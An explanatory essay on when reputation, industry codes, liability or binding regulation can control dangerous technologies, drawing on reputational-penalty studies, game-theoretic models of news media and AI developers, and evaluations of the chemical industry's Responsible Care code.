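# When Self-Regulation Fails: Choosing Between Reputation, Industry Codes, Liability and Binding Law for Dangerous Technologies

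## What makes a technology dangerous, and what can be done about it

Dangerous technologies range from steam boilers and medicines to nuclear reactors, laboratory-made organisms and, lately, advanced artificial intelligence. A mistake by the maker can kill people, sometimes in large numbers, and sometimes people who never bought or used the technology. Societies control these technologies through a mixture of law, private rules and economic pressure. Outright bans are rare because the technologies are also useful, so most of the argument is about who should write the safety rules. Firms usually know the technology best, but the state can punish those who break the rules.

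### Who makes the rule

Self-regulation means rules that firms or scientists set for themselves, individually or as a group, without legal compulsion. Binding regulation means rules that a public authority sets or adopts, with legal penalties or loss of permission for those who break them. Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body writes and enforces the rules, while a public agency can approve, overrule or replace them.

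*Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a literature review for the British government, found that scholars and practitioners do not use these terms consistently, so it uses a five-step scale. The scale runs from tacit schemes, in which the state plays almost no explicit part, to arrangements in which regulator and industry jointly operate rules based on statute.

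In *Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), the law professor Cary Coglianese describes every regulatory instrument as having a regulator, a target, a command and some consequence. Self-regulation differs from government regulation only in who the regulator is, so it isn't necessarily less strict. A trade association can require one particular valve on every tank, while a government agency can merely tell each firm to write a safety plan. Commands can prescribe means (install ventilation), ends (keep the fumes below a set concentration) or planning (work out your own rules and follow them). Planning gives the firm the most freedom but makes the regulator most dependent on the firm's competence and candour.

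American securities markets show how supervision works in practice. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, a stock exchange must file any change to its rules with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. The Commission then has 45 days from publication, which it can extend to 90, to approve the change, reject it or open proceedings. If it does none of these, the change counts as approved. New fees and interpretations of existing rules take effect on filing, but the Commission can suspend them within 60 days.

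The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on how agencies work, calls this "audited" self-regulation. Its report *The Use of Audited Self-Regulation as a Regulatory Technique* (1994) recommends it only where the agency can still enforce the rules itself, review the private body's decisions, and amend or repeal its rules. ACUS surveyed agencies' experience and found that effective programmes typically had organised and expert members with a motive to comply, clear rules that an outsider could apply objectively, and an agency that knew enough to audit the work. Programmes that agencies ended or never started lacked at least one of these. ACUS also warned of uneven enforcement, barriers to new competitors, and capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the industry it oversees.

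Firms also answer to customers, courts and insurers, none of whom need a rulebook to make carelessness expensive.

| Instrument | Who sets the rule | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Nobody; buyers and investors have expectations | Buyers, investors, journalists | The firm loses future business |
| A firm's own policy | The firm | Its own staff | Internal discipline, or nothing |
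| Industry code | A trade or professional body | That body, or auditors it hires | Expulsion, bad publicity, or nothing |
| Regulatory threat | The industry, hoping to forestall a law | Legislators and agencies | Government imposes its own rules |
| Supervised self-regulation | An industry body, subject to a public agency | The industry body, then the agency | The body imposes penalties; the agency can step in |
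| Liability | Courts and legislatures, mostly as a general duty of care | Injured people and their lawyers | The firm pays damages |
| Insurance | The insurer, as a condition of cover | The insurer's inspectors | Dearer cover, or none |
| Binding regulation | A legislature or agency | Public inspectors | Fines, prosecution, closure |

Licensing is a form of binding regulation in which a firm must obtain permission before starting an activity, and the authority can withdraw that permission. Firms are therefore checked before they can cause harm, whereas liability and reputation work mostly by making firms fear the consequences of an accident.

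### Five features of a hazard

No instrument in the table suits every danger. Concern for reputation can restrain a restaurant, which will probably lose customers if it poisons them, but a laboratory that releases a virus may have no customers. Five features of a hazard explain most of these differences.

The size of the worst case is the first thing to consider because it limits how much anyone can learn by trial and error. *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (Klinke and Renn, 2006) describes a "normal" range of hazards for which probability multiplied by damage is a fair summary of the threat. Outside that range, where the possible damage is very large and the estimates are poor, the product leaves out important information. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as one certain death, but few governments would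 treat them alike.

Who bears the harm matters because only some victims can take their business elsewhere. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), quoted in a university course's *Book Review*, the sociologist Charles Perrow listed risks to operators, passengers, innocent bystanders and future generations. Passengers can choose another airline, but bystanders and future generations have no such choice. They suffer third-party harm, which is harm to people who are not customers, workers or investors of the firm that causes it.

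The more often a technology causes accidents, the easier it is to measure how dangerous it is. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, from the American road-safety agency, estimates 36,640 deaths for that year, down from 39,254 in 2024. With numbers this large, a regulator can see within a year or two whether roads are getting safer. Reactor operators may work a whole career without a serious accident, but that proves little about whether their reactor is safe. Even if a plant had a one percent chance of disaster each year, it would have about a two in three chance of running for forty years without one.

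Reputation and liability can restrain a firm only if someone can trace the harm to it. An exploded boiler can be traced through its maker's plate, but smoke from a power station mixes with smoke from other sources, so the deaths it causes are hard to trace to that station. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, respiratory illness caused by American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010.

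Finally, reversibility is whether people can stop the harm and repair the damage. Deaths are permanent in any accident, but a car crash is over in seconds, and people can often clean up a polluted river. An organism that reproduces keeps spreading after its makers recognise their mistake.

Four of the five features correspond to criteria that Klinke and Renn take from the German Advisory Council on Global Change, whose longer list also covers delay, geographical spread and the capacity of a hazard to provoke social conflict. The fifth, traceability, is added because it matters for choosing between the instruments.

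| | Car | Chemical plant | Nuclear reactor | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single event | Usually a few deaths | Thousands of deaths nearby | Dozens of early deaths, thousands of later cancers, mass evacuation | A pandemic |
| Who bears it | Occupants, other road users | Workers and neighbours | Neighbours; later generations, through waste | Anyone, anywhere |
| How often | Daily | Rarely | Very rarely | Unknown |
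| Traceable to a firm? | Usually, though the driver is often at fault | An explosion, yes; slow leaks, less so | Yes | Perhaps never |
| Reversible? | The event ends at once | Partly, through clean-up | Over decades | Probably not, once it spreads |

These classifications are rough. Klinke and Renn put nuclear power and large chemical facilities in their "sword of Damocles" class, for hazards with low probability and very high damage. They put biological weapons in a class named after the one-eyed Cyclops, because people can picture the damage but can hardly estimate the probability. They leave out car accidents because each does limited damage and the large toll comes from the number of cars.

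The death tolls from reactor accidents may be lower than readers expect. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts roughly 35 early deaths from Chernobyl in 1986 and about 4,000 projected deaths from cancer. It projects no radiation deaths from Three Mile Island in 1979 and practically none from Fukushima in 2011, where the evacuation killed about fifty ill and elderly people. On those figures, American coal plants did more than three times as much harm in 2010 as Chernobyl. People fear rare disasters more than a steady toll of deaths, and they have some reason to. As the article acknowledges, a low count of past deaths is weak evidence of how bad the worst accident could be.

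### Why firms take too little care

A firm that weighs the cost of a precaution only against its own losses ignores the losses to others, which economists call externalities.

Suppose a chemical company can run a backup cooling system for $10 million a year, and the system would cut the yearly chance of an explosion from 2 percent to 1 percent. An explosion would cost the company $200 million in wrecked plant and lost production, and it would cost the town next door $1.8 billion. The system is worth $2 million a year to the company (1 percent of $200 million), so the company doesn't buy it. But the system is worth $20 million a year to the company and town together (1 percent of $2 billion). Without it, the company is on average $8 million a year better off and the town $18 million a year worse off.

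The managers in this example may mean well and know the odds exactly. They would install the system if an explosion cost the company $1 billion, and the instruments in the first table are different ways to make the company bear that cost or to require the system outright. Customers might leave the company after an explosion (the reputational penalty), but most people in the town are not its customers. Courts might award the town its full losses, but a company worth $600 million is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, so it still has too little reason to buy the system.

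A careless regulator can also require a precaution that costs more than it saves. If the cooling system cost $30 million a year, requiring it would leave the company and the town together $10 million a year worse off. To judge this correctly, a regulator needs the price and both probabilities, and the company usually has better figures for all three. With a new technology, perhaps nobody has them.

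### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave this difficulty its standard form in 1980. While a technology is young and easy to redirect, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then owners have invested in the technology, workers have trained for it, and customers have arranged their lives around it, so all of them will resist change.

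Taken literally, Collingridge's dilemma implies that all control of technology is futile, which experience refutes. *Social Control of Technological Risks* examines when the dilemma is a real obstacle. New technologies often cause familiar kinds of harm because, as the article puts it, "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table". A new kind of engine still emits gases that regulators already know how to deal with, though they tend to act late. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road before requiring anyone to clean them up, and the delay was tolerable because the air recovers. According to the article, catching up counts as success only if the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible change.

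The risks of aviation and nuclear power were less well understood but easier to control. Competent organisations ran a limited number of sites or standardised machines, almost everyone agreed that safety should be strict, and engineers could add many layers of protection without knowing which one they would need. Risky scientific research has been easier to restrain than its obscure dangers would suggest, because public funders can withhold money and the researchers know one another. This last group of cases proves little, according to the article, because the experts may have judged the risks well or may have taken a risk and been lucky.

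Control has worked worst where scientists discovered a new kind of harm from products already on sale everywhere, such as the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. It has also worked badly where the danger depends on what millions of users choose to do, and where one name covers loosely related techniques, so that a law written around the name restricts harmless activities and misses dangerous ones. The article lists synthetic biology and artificial intelligence among these loosely defined fields.

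Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more than they read the remedies. He recommended keeping alternative technologies available, designing systems that tolerate error, and limiting how much a society depends on any one technology. Many small units are easier to abandon than a few enormous ones. On this view, how reversible a technology is depends partly on choices people make at the design stage, often without noticing.

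A legislature that could act overnight would still face Collingridge's dilemma. Real legislatures also face what legal scholars call the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than law. This happens even with well-understood machines such as cars. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that the American road-safety agency delayed the deadline for automatic emergency braking on new cars by two years. The agency had estimated that the requirement, once fully phased in, would prevent 362 deaths and 24,000 injuries.

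*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) proposes building scheduled reviews into the law from the start and updating it as evidence arrives. This suits hazards like cars, which produce new evidence every day, but it suits an engineered pathogen much less well because the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe. The paper therefore treats extreme outcomes separately and recommends that regulators work through scenarios for them in advance.

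Anyone responsible for a dangerous technology therefore has to choose with incomplete knowledge, and waiting is one of the choices. For which hazards is a firm's concern for its reputation enough? When can an industry code, the threat of a law or the prospect of paying damages make up for what reputation fails to do? When must a public authority set binding rules, given that it too can be ignorant, slow or captured by the industry it regulates?

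## When reputation makes a firm careful

A firm that expects to deal with the same customers for years has a reason to be careful even where no law requires it. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler made this argument in 1981, and Carl Shapiro developed it in 1983. Buyers often can't judge a product before they pay for it, but they can refuse to buy again. A firm that barely breaks even on each sale loses little when customers leave, so the threat works only if the firm earns more from them than it could earn elsewhere. Klein and Leffler therefore argued that a price above cost keeps sellers honest. Shapiro saw the extra profit as a firm's return on the lean early years it spent building its reputation.

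### What a firm has to lose

Suppose a precaution costs c a year. If the firm skips it, there is a chance q that somebody discovers the lapse and traces it to the firm. Customers, lenders and suppliers then take away business worth V, which is today's value of the profits that business would have brought. (Business that earns $40 million a year for ever is worth $400 million to a firm that discounts the future at 10 percent a year.) Skipping the precaution saves c and costs q × V on average, so the firm takes the precaution if

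c < q × V

Comparing a single year is enough, because the firm faces the same choice each year and the calculation gives the same result.

Suppose a precaution costs $10 million, and a firm would lose $400 million in future business if it were caught skipping it. If the chance of discovery is 5 percent, skipping the precaution costs the firm $20 million on average, so the firm takes it. If the chance is 0.5 percent, skipping it costs only $2 million on average, and the firm does better to keep its $10 million. The danger to the public is the same in both cases, but the firm takes the precaution only when the chance of discovery is above 2.5 percent.

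The condition does not include the harm itself, so a lapse that could kill ten thousand people matters no more to the firm than one that could kill ten, unless it is easier to discover or makes customers angrier. V is also capped, because a firm cannot lose more than its whole value. Even if an explosion wiped out the $600 million chemical company in the earlier example, its $10 million cooling system would be worth only $6 million a year to the owners (1 percent of $600 million).

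Where accidents are rare, q stays low however good the press is, because most lapses have no visible result. An insider who speaks out or an inspector who publishes findings can raise q before anyone gets hurt. V is small for a firm that is close to bankruptcy or whose customers have no alternative. It may also look smaller to a manager who plans to leave in two years than to shareholders who will stay.

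### Fraud and pollution

Economists estimate the reputational penalty from share prices. They compare the change in a firm's share price around the first news of misconduct with the change they would have expected from the movement of the whole market. They then subtract the fines, damages and clean-up costs that investors could expect the firm to pay, and count the rest of the loss as lost reputation. Any error in estimating those costs therefore also distorts the estimate of lost reputation.

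The reputational penalty for accounting fraud is severe. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 enforcement actions that US federal authorities brought against firms for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, the firms lost 38 percent of their market value as the news came out. About a quarter of that loss corrected a share price that the false accounts had inflated, and about 9 percent reflected expected fines and lawsuits. The remaining two thirds was lost reputation, more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. For every dollar that the false accounts had added to its value, a firm lost that dollar and a further $3.08.

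Those figures cover only firms that the authorities caught. Karpoff and colleagues very roughly estimate the chance of detection at 40 percent by dividing the number of enforcement actions by the number of firms that corrected their published accounts. Fraud that nobody noticed appears in neither number, so the true chance could be much lower.

Polluters lose far less. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that share prices fall when firms break environmental law, but only by about as much as the legal penalties cost. They concluded that legal penalties do most to discipline polluters and reputation does very little. According to a summary of the study published under the same title by Mirova, an investment firm, the sample held 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Shares fell by an average of 1.69 percent when the press first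 reported an allegation, and by 1.58 percent when the first report was of formal charges. Legal penalties, where the researchers could find them, averaged 2.26 percent of a firm's market value, while share prices fell by an average of only 0.62 percent.

That last comparison overstates the gap. Many cases first reached the newspaper when the firm settled, and by then investors had probably heard about them. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), an earlier working paper covering 283 cases, found practically no change in share prices on the day of a settlement report. According to Mirova, if the later study leaves out cases first reported at settlement, reputation accounts for about a fifth of the loss in share value, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

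Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the original analysis and confirmed its result, though Wehrly had also worked on the original. In more recent data, they found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the firms' market value. The dollar amount should matter to a manager deciding whether to buy a $10 million filter, but the manager may never hear about a fine that is tiny relative to the firm's value.

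Investors punish fraud much harder than pollution because fraud wrongs customers or lenders, whose trust the company needs for future business. The 1999 working paper gives the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The fishermen downstream suffer, but they don't buy electroplating. The company's customers get the same plating as before and have no direct reason to pay less for it. Harm to third parties can therefore leave V near zero even when q is high.

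Another possible explanation in the working paper is that the average environmental violation did little damage and deserved little punishment. British evidence helps to distinguish the two explanations. Until early 2011, British financial regulators announced a case only once, after they had finished investigating and set the fine, and shareholders in Britain rarely sued. Investors therefore learned about the misconduct and the fine together and did not have to guess the legal costs. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) used these announcements and found that reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fines. The losses occurred only when the firm had wronged its customers or investors. When the victims did not trade with the firm, as with money laundering, the announcement had no effect on the share price.

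Armour and colleagues found no relation between the size of a fine and the reputational loss, even though regulators were supposed to set higher fines for more serious breaches. This counts against the simpler explanation that reputational losses reflect how serious the breach was. The offences were all financial, so the result applies to factories only by analogy, but it fits what the American studies found for factories. Armour and his co-authors concluded on the economics site VoxEU that regulators should impose much greater penalties for wrongs to third parties.

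By contrast, *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction* (Flammer, 2013) examined environmental news about all listed American companies from 1980 to 2009 and found that share prices fell significantly after reports of irresponsible behaviour. But some or all of that fall may reflect the fines investors expected rather than damage to reputation. Even where the victims are customers or investors, reputational losses may be smaller than the fraud figures suggest. Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017), whom Armour and colleagues cite, found smaller losses in a large sample of corporate lawsuits, perhaps because the sample included milder cases.

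A firm can also restore its reputation without repairing the harm it caused. In *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues followed firms before and after major violations such as oil spills. The firms did more to build their reputations afterwards, but they aimed these efforts at consumers whatever the violation, and the people they had harmed typically did not benefit. Share prices still rose in response to these efforts.

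### What publicity can do

If customers and investors care about a danger but cannot see it, publishing information about it can raise q. The best-known example is the American Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986. Factories must report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and the government publishes the figures. The law requires only disclosure, so any punishment for the releases themselves has to come from others, such as customers and investors.

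The economist James Hamilton found in 1995 that when the Inventory's first figures came out, the shares of the most polluting firms fell by more than market movements would explain. Later studies supported his finding, according to *Shareholders and the environment*, a review of 139 share-price studies (Capelle-Blancard, Desroziers and Scholtens, 2021). Investors had apparently not known how much some of these firms released. They may have been thinking more of future lawsuits and stricter rules than of offended customers. If so, the Inventory worked by making legal penalties easier to foresee.

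Researchers still disagree about how much pollution the Toxics Release Inventory prevented. Reported releases fell steeply in the 1990s, but companies mostly estimate their own releases, so part of the fall may have come from changes in the estimates rather than in actual pollution. Congress also strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so some factories would have had to cut their emissions even without the Inventory.

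Reputation works more easily through crash-test ratings because the person who reads the rating will ride in the car. The ratings also don't depend on waiting for an accident. A laboratory crashes the car and publishes the result, so any weakness the test measures is almost certain to come to light, and q is close to one. For weaknesses the test doesn't measure, q can be much lower. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, tested seven small sport utility vehicles that had earned its top rating for protecting the driver when a front corner of the car hits an obstacle. Only one would have earned the same rating on the passenger's side. A rating that covers only the people inside the car also gives the manufacturer no reason to protect pedestrians.

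Airlines are another business whose customers are the likely victims, and their share prices respond to fault. Capelle-Blancard and colleagues report that Mitchell and Maloney (1989) found significant losses after crashes caused by pilots but not after crashes caused by aircraft defects. Passengers' reactions may not fully explain the losses, though. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) found that losses rose with the number of deaths and serious injuries but were unrelated to the expected fall in ticket sales, so investors seem to have been reacting more to likely damages claims than to lost customers. A crash can also hurt other airlines, because a whole industry may share a reputation.

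Chemical disasters mostly harm neighbours and workers, but the worst have also sharply lowered share prices. After gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in the Indian city of Bhopal in 1984, the company's shares lost about a quarter of their value within days, according to Kalra and co-authors (1995). Shares in other makers of hazardous chemicals lost about 2 percent. Ordinary accidents reduce share prices much less. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna (2010) examined 64 accidents at petrochemical plants around the world and found an average fall of 1.2 percent over the first few days, rising to 4.5 percent for the serious ones. Carpentier and Suret (2015) followed 161 accidents for about a year each and found no significant loss on average by the end.

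Across the studies that Capelle-Blancard and colleagues reviewed, news of environmental harm lowers a firm's share price by about 2 percent on average, but the median drop is only 0.6 percent because a few catastrophes raise the average. Good environmental news raises the price by 0.2 percent on average, with a median of zero.

The Brazilian mining company Vale shows how little a company's reputation may suffer, even when everybody knows it was responsible for a disaster, if its customers mainly want its product. In 2015 a dam burst at a mine that Vale owned jointly with the Australian company BHP, and 19 people died. The chief executive who took over at Vale in 2017 told staff that such a disaster must never happen again. In January 2019 a Vale dam at Brumadinho collapsed and killed more than 250 people. Vale's shares in New York fell 8 percent that day and 18 percent on the next trading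 day, but by July they were back in their old range. The collapse contributed to the recovery by making iron ore scarce, which raised its price by half. The recovery therefore hides some lasting damage, since a mining company with sound dams would have gained from the higher price. Even so, Capelle-Blancard and colleagues conclude that only shareholders who sold soon after the collapse were likely to have lost money.

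### Journalists in place of regulators

Two groups of researchers have studied whether news coverage could make AI developers careful where governments have not yet written rules. Both use evolutionary game theory, which studies large populations of players who tend to copy strategies that earn more than average. Neither model contains data about real companies, so the models can only show what conditions would have to hold for news coverage to have this effect.

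*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models the choices of AI developers and users. A developer makes either a safe product, at extra cost, or an unsafe one, and profits from every user who adopts it. A user gains from a safe product and loses twice as much from an unsafe one, but cannot tell them apart. Users can always adopt, never adopt, follow a free news source that is right half the time, or pay for one that investigates. In one set of runs, the paid source costs 0.05 and is right nine times in ten, while safety costs the developer 0.2.

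| What the user does | Safe product: user / developer | Unsafe product: user / developer |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopts | 0 / −0.2 | 0 / 0 |
| Always adopts | 0.4 / 0.2 | −0.8 / 0.4 |
| Follows the free source | 0.2 / 0 | −0.4 / 0.2 |
| Pays for a good report | 0.31 / 0.16 | −0.13 / 0.04 |

In the first three rows the developer earns 0.2 more by being unsafe. Only users who pay for good reports treat safe and unsafe products differently. If a report is right with probability a, these readers adopt a safe product with probability a and an unsafe one with probability 1 − a, so being safe raises a developer's chance of a sale by 2a − 1. Let r be the share of users who read good reports, b the profit on a sale and c the cost of safety. Safe development then pays if

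c < r × (2a − 1) × b

This condition has the same form as c < q × V. The share of users who read reports and the accuracy of those reports replace q, the chance of discovery, and the sale replaces V, the future business. With the numbers in the table, safety is profitable only if more than 62.5 percent of users read accurate reports. If safety cost half as much, about 31 percent would be enough.

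Users must also find the reports worth buying, and the payoffs imply that they do only when between about 30 and 88 percent of developers are safe. Above that range, a user does better to trust every developer and save the price of the report, and below it, to adopt nothing.

In simulations by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, developers alternate between safe and unsafe conduct. Good reporting makes unsafe products unprofitable, so developers become safe. Users then stop paying for reports, unsafe developers return to exploit users, and good reporting becomes valuable again. Safe conduct survives in these cycles if reports are accurate and neither reports nor safety cost too much. The most they could cost was about 0.35 for a report and 0.25 for safety, compared with the 0.4 that a developer earns from a sale. Reports have to be more accurate as either cost rises.

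Developers and users can also get stuck in a state where no developer is safe and no user adopts anything, because nobody gains by changing alone. In one comparison, the cycles continued when half the developers started out safe, but safety and adoption collapsed when only 45 percent did. Of more than a million starting mixtures, 38.6 percent ended in collapse. Smaller simulated populations, whose members occasionally tried a new strategy at random, recovered, so the collapse may be less permanent than the equations imply.

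The good source in this model always investigates. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) makes the journalists self-interested as well, and adds regulators as a fourth group of players. An investigation has a cost but always produces the right answer. Guessing avoids that cost but is sometimes wrong. Journalists earn a reputational reward for being right and suffer a loss for being wrong. If every user follows the news, a journalist does better by investigating when the cost is less than the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the sum of the reward and the loss. Like the firms they write about, journalists are careful only if they would lose enough by being careless.

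When reporting on developers is reliable, developers in this model behave safely, users trust them, and regulators can stop spending money on enforcement. When the rewards for accuracy and the penalties for error are both low, factual reporting collapses and unsafe development spreads. Balabanova and colleagues also modelled journalists who investigate regulators instead of developers. Binding regulation was still necessary in that case, but the regulators had a reason to do their work.

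Both models make some assumptions that favor the media. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give each user a single source with no political or commercial bias, though they acknowledge that real readers face many conflicting sources. In most of the runs by Balabanova and colleagues, even an unsafe product leaves its user slightly better off, so users have little reason to refuse it.

A more serious limit is that the two-player model covers only harm to the user, as when a health chatbot gives a patient bad advice or a service leaks private conversations. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues say that harm to society at large would need a substantially different model. If an AI product is safe for its user but dangerous to strangers, the user has no selfish reason to pay for a report about the danger. The share of users who read such reports then falls towards zero, and the developer no longer profits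 from safety, however accurate the journalists are.

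## Industry codes with and without sanctions: chemicals and nuclear power

Most people can't tell a careful chemical company from a careless one, so an accident at one company damages trust in all of them. After Bhopal, for example, shares in rival companies fell. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) gives similar cases from other industries. When one drug company recalled a product, shares in fifty rivals fell by about 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company that issued the recall. Governments sometimes treat an industry as a unit too. The US government could not work out which firms had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up.

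### A reputation held in common

Each company keeps all the money it saves on safety but bears only part of the loss when the public stops trusting the industry. A shared reputation therefore has the same weakness as a fishery, where each boat keeps its whole catch but bears only part of the loss when the fish run out.

Suppose an industry has 100 firms of equal size. A precaution costs a firm $1 million and saves the industry as a whole $5 million in lost trust. The firm that pays gets back only its own hundredth of that saving, or $50,000. If all 100 firms take the precaution, each ends up $4 million better off. But a firm that skips it while the other 99 pay ends up $4.95 million better off, so every firm prefers to leave safety to the rest. This is free-riding. If N firms share equally in a benefit B, a firm gains from a precaution that costs c only if

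c < B / N

A code with penalties changes the calculation. If the code's enforcers catch a shirking firm with probability p, and the firm then loses S, it complies when

c < B / N + p × S

In the example, p × S must exceed $950,000. If enforcers have a one in ten chance of catching a lapse, the penalty must exceed $9.5 million.

Differences in firm size help codes get started. A company with 30 percent of the industry would get back $1.5 million of the $5 million, so it would pay for the precaution even if no other firm did. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a few large members often provide what a whole group needs. A large firm such as DuPont may therefore support a code even if it expects smaller firms to free-ride on it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects frontier AI companies to face the same collective problem, because an "AI Three Mile Island"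 would hurt all of them.

A code can also attract dirty firms. A company can cite its membership to reassure worried neighbours, or as evidence in court that it followed accepted practice. This is most useful to firms with the most to hide, so if joining requires little and nobody checks, they have the strongest reason to join, and outsiders no longer learn anything useful from a firm's membership. Economists call this adverse selection, a term from insurance, where the people most likely to make a claim are the most eager to buy cover.

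### Responsible Care

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's attempt to repair its shared reputation after Bhopal. Canadian producers started it in the mid-1980s, and the main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1989. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In the industry's own polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

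The association made the code a condition of membership. The code had ten guiding principles and more than a hundred management practices, grouped into six sets, on matters such as pollution, plant safety, emergency plans and the conduct of suppliers and customers. Companies had to organise work in these areas, but the practices set no targets for the results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose how and by how much. King and Lenox point out that it could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

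Enforcement was gentle. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it never did, partly because American competition law limits how far rival firms may punish one another. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". According to Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, at first only an outside consultant saw each company's results. From 1996 the association gave the names of laggards to a committee of its board, and in 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and send them the ranking, but it never published individual results.

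The code also required companies to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an American campaign organisation, telephoned 192 plants to ask nine questions about those policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent of the plants responded, and only 17 percent of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question.

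King and Lenox tested whether the code reduced pollution anyway. They matched the figures that factories report to the Toxics Release Inventory with data on factory size. Their sample covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of these firms were members. They tended to be large, so they owned roughly a third of the factories.

King and Lenox weighted chemicals by how harmful they are, based on the size of spill that triggers an emergency report to the government. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally release in each branch of the industry and each year. A factory's score was the difference between that estimate and its actual releases. They averaged the scores of a firm's factories to get a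 score for the firm, and used the change from one year to the next to measure whether it was improving relative to others in its business.

The firms that joined were larger, better known and more specialised in chemicals, as one would expect, since such firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also polluted more than other firms in the same branches and more often worked in highly polluting branches, which is consistent with adverse selection. But King and Lenox found no sign that heavy polluters joined in large numbers after 1990 or that cleaner firms left, so the membership was not getting steadily worse.

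Members improved more slowly than non-members, but this difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own past. That comparison rules out hidden permanent differences between firms, but they could estimate the code's effect only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their releases more fully than others did, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Still, membership did not speed up improvement in any of the calculations.

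Toxicity-weighted releases from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have improved non-members' conduct more than members', perhaps because it drew critics' attention to the companies outside it.

The code did seem to protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after Bhopal than before, and that this harm shrank after Responsible Care began. So investors became less worried about accidents at other companies during the same years in which members cleaned up no faster than non-members. A trade association can save its reputation by changing what people believe, unlike a fishing community, which can save its fishery only by leaving fish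 in the water.

### More pollution, fewer accidents

Any comparison of members with non-members may mislead, because firms choose whether to join. The code may look worse than it is if firms with stubborn pollution problems join to get help, or better than it is if firms that plan to clean up anyway join for the credit.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the factory they were studying. Suppose local pressure forces a company to clean up its factory in New Jersey. Membership then costs the company less extra effort, so it joins, and its factory in Louisiana becomes a member too. Nothing else has changed in Louisiana, so a change in pollution there is probably the code's doing. (The method fails if the company copies its cleaner equipment from one factory to the other.)

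The final version of the study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 factories from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a factory's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar factories outside the code. Pollution across all the factories was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference equals about four years of progress. In an earlier draft, most calculations showed no effect and several showed an increase of 7 to 9 percent. The size of the increase is uncertain, but the two economists never found that the code reduced pollution on average.

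The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 such accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. In their slides on the same research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, members' plants had more accidents than others, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The estimated reduction therefore depends on how many accidents members' plants would have had without the code.

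To work this out, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a law that forced factories to cut certain hazardous air pollutants whether or not they joined the code. Firms that released a lot of these pollutants had to clean up anyway, so the code's pollution requirements cost them little extra and they were more likely to join. The researchers argue that the law had no direct effect on accidents. A company complies with it by burning or absorbing the fumes before they leave the plant, which does not stop a tank from bursting.

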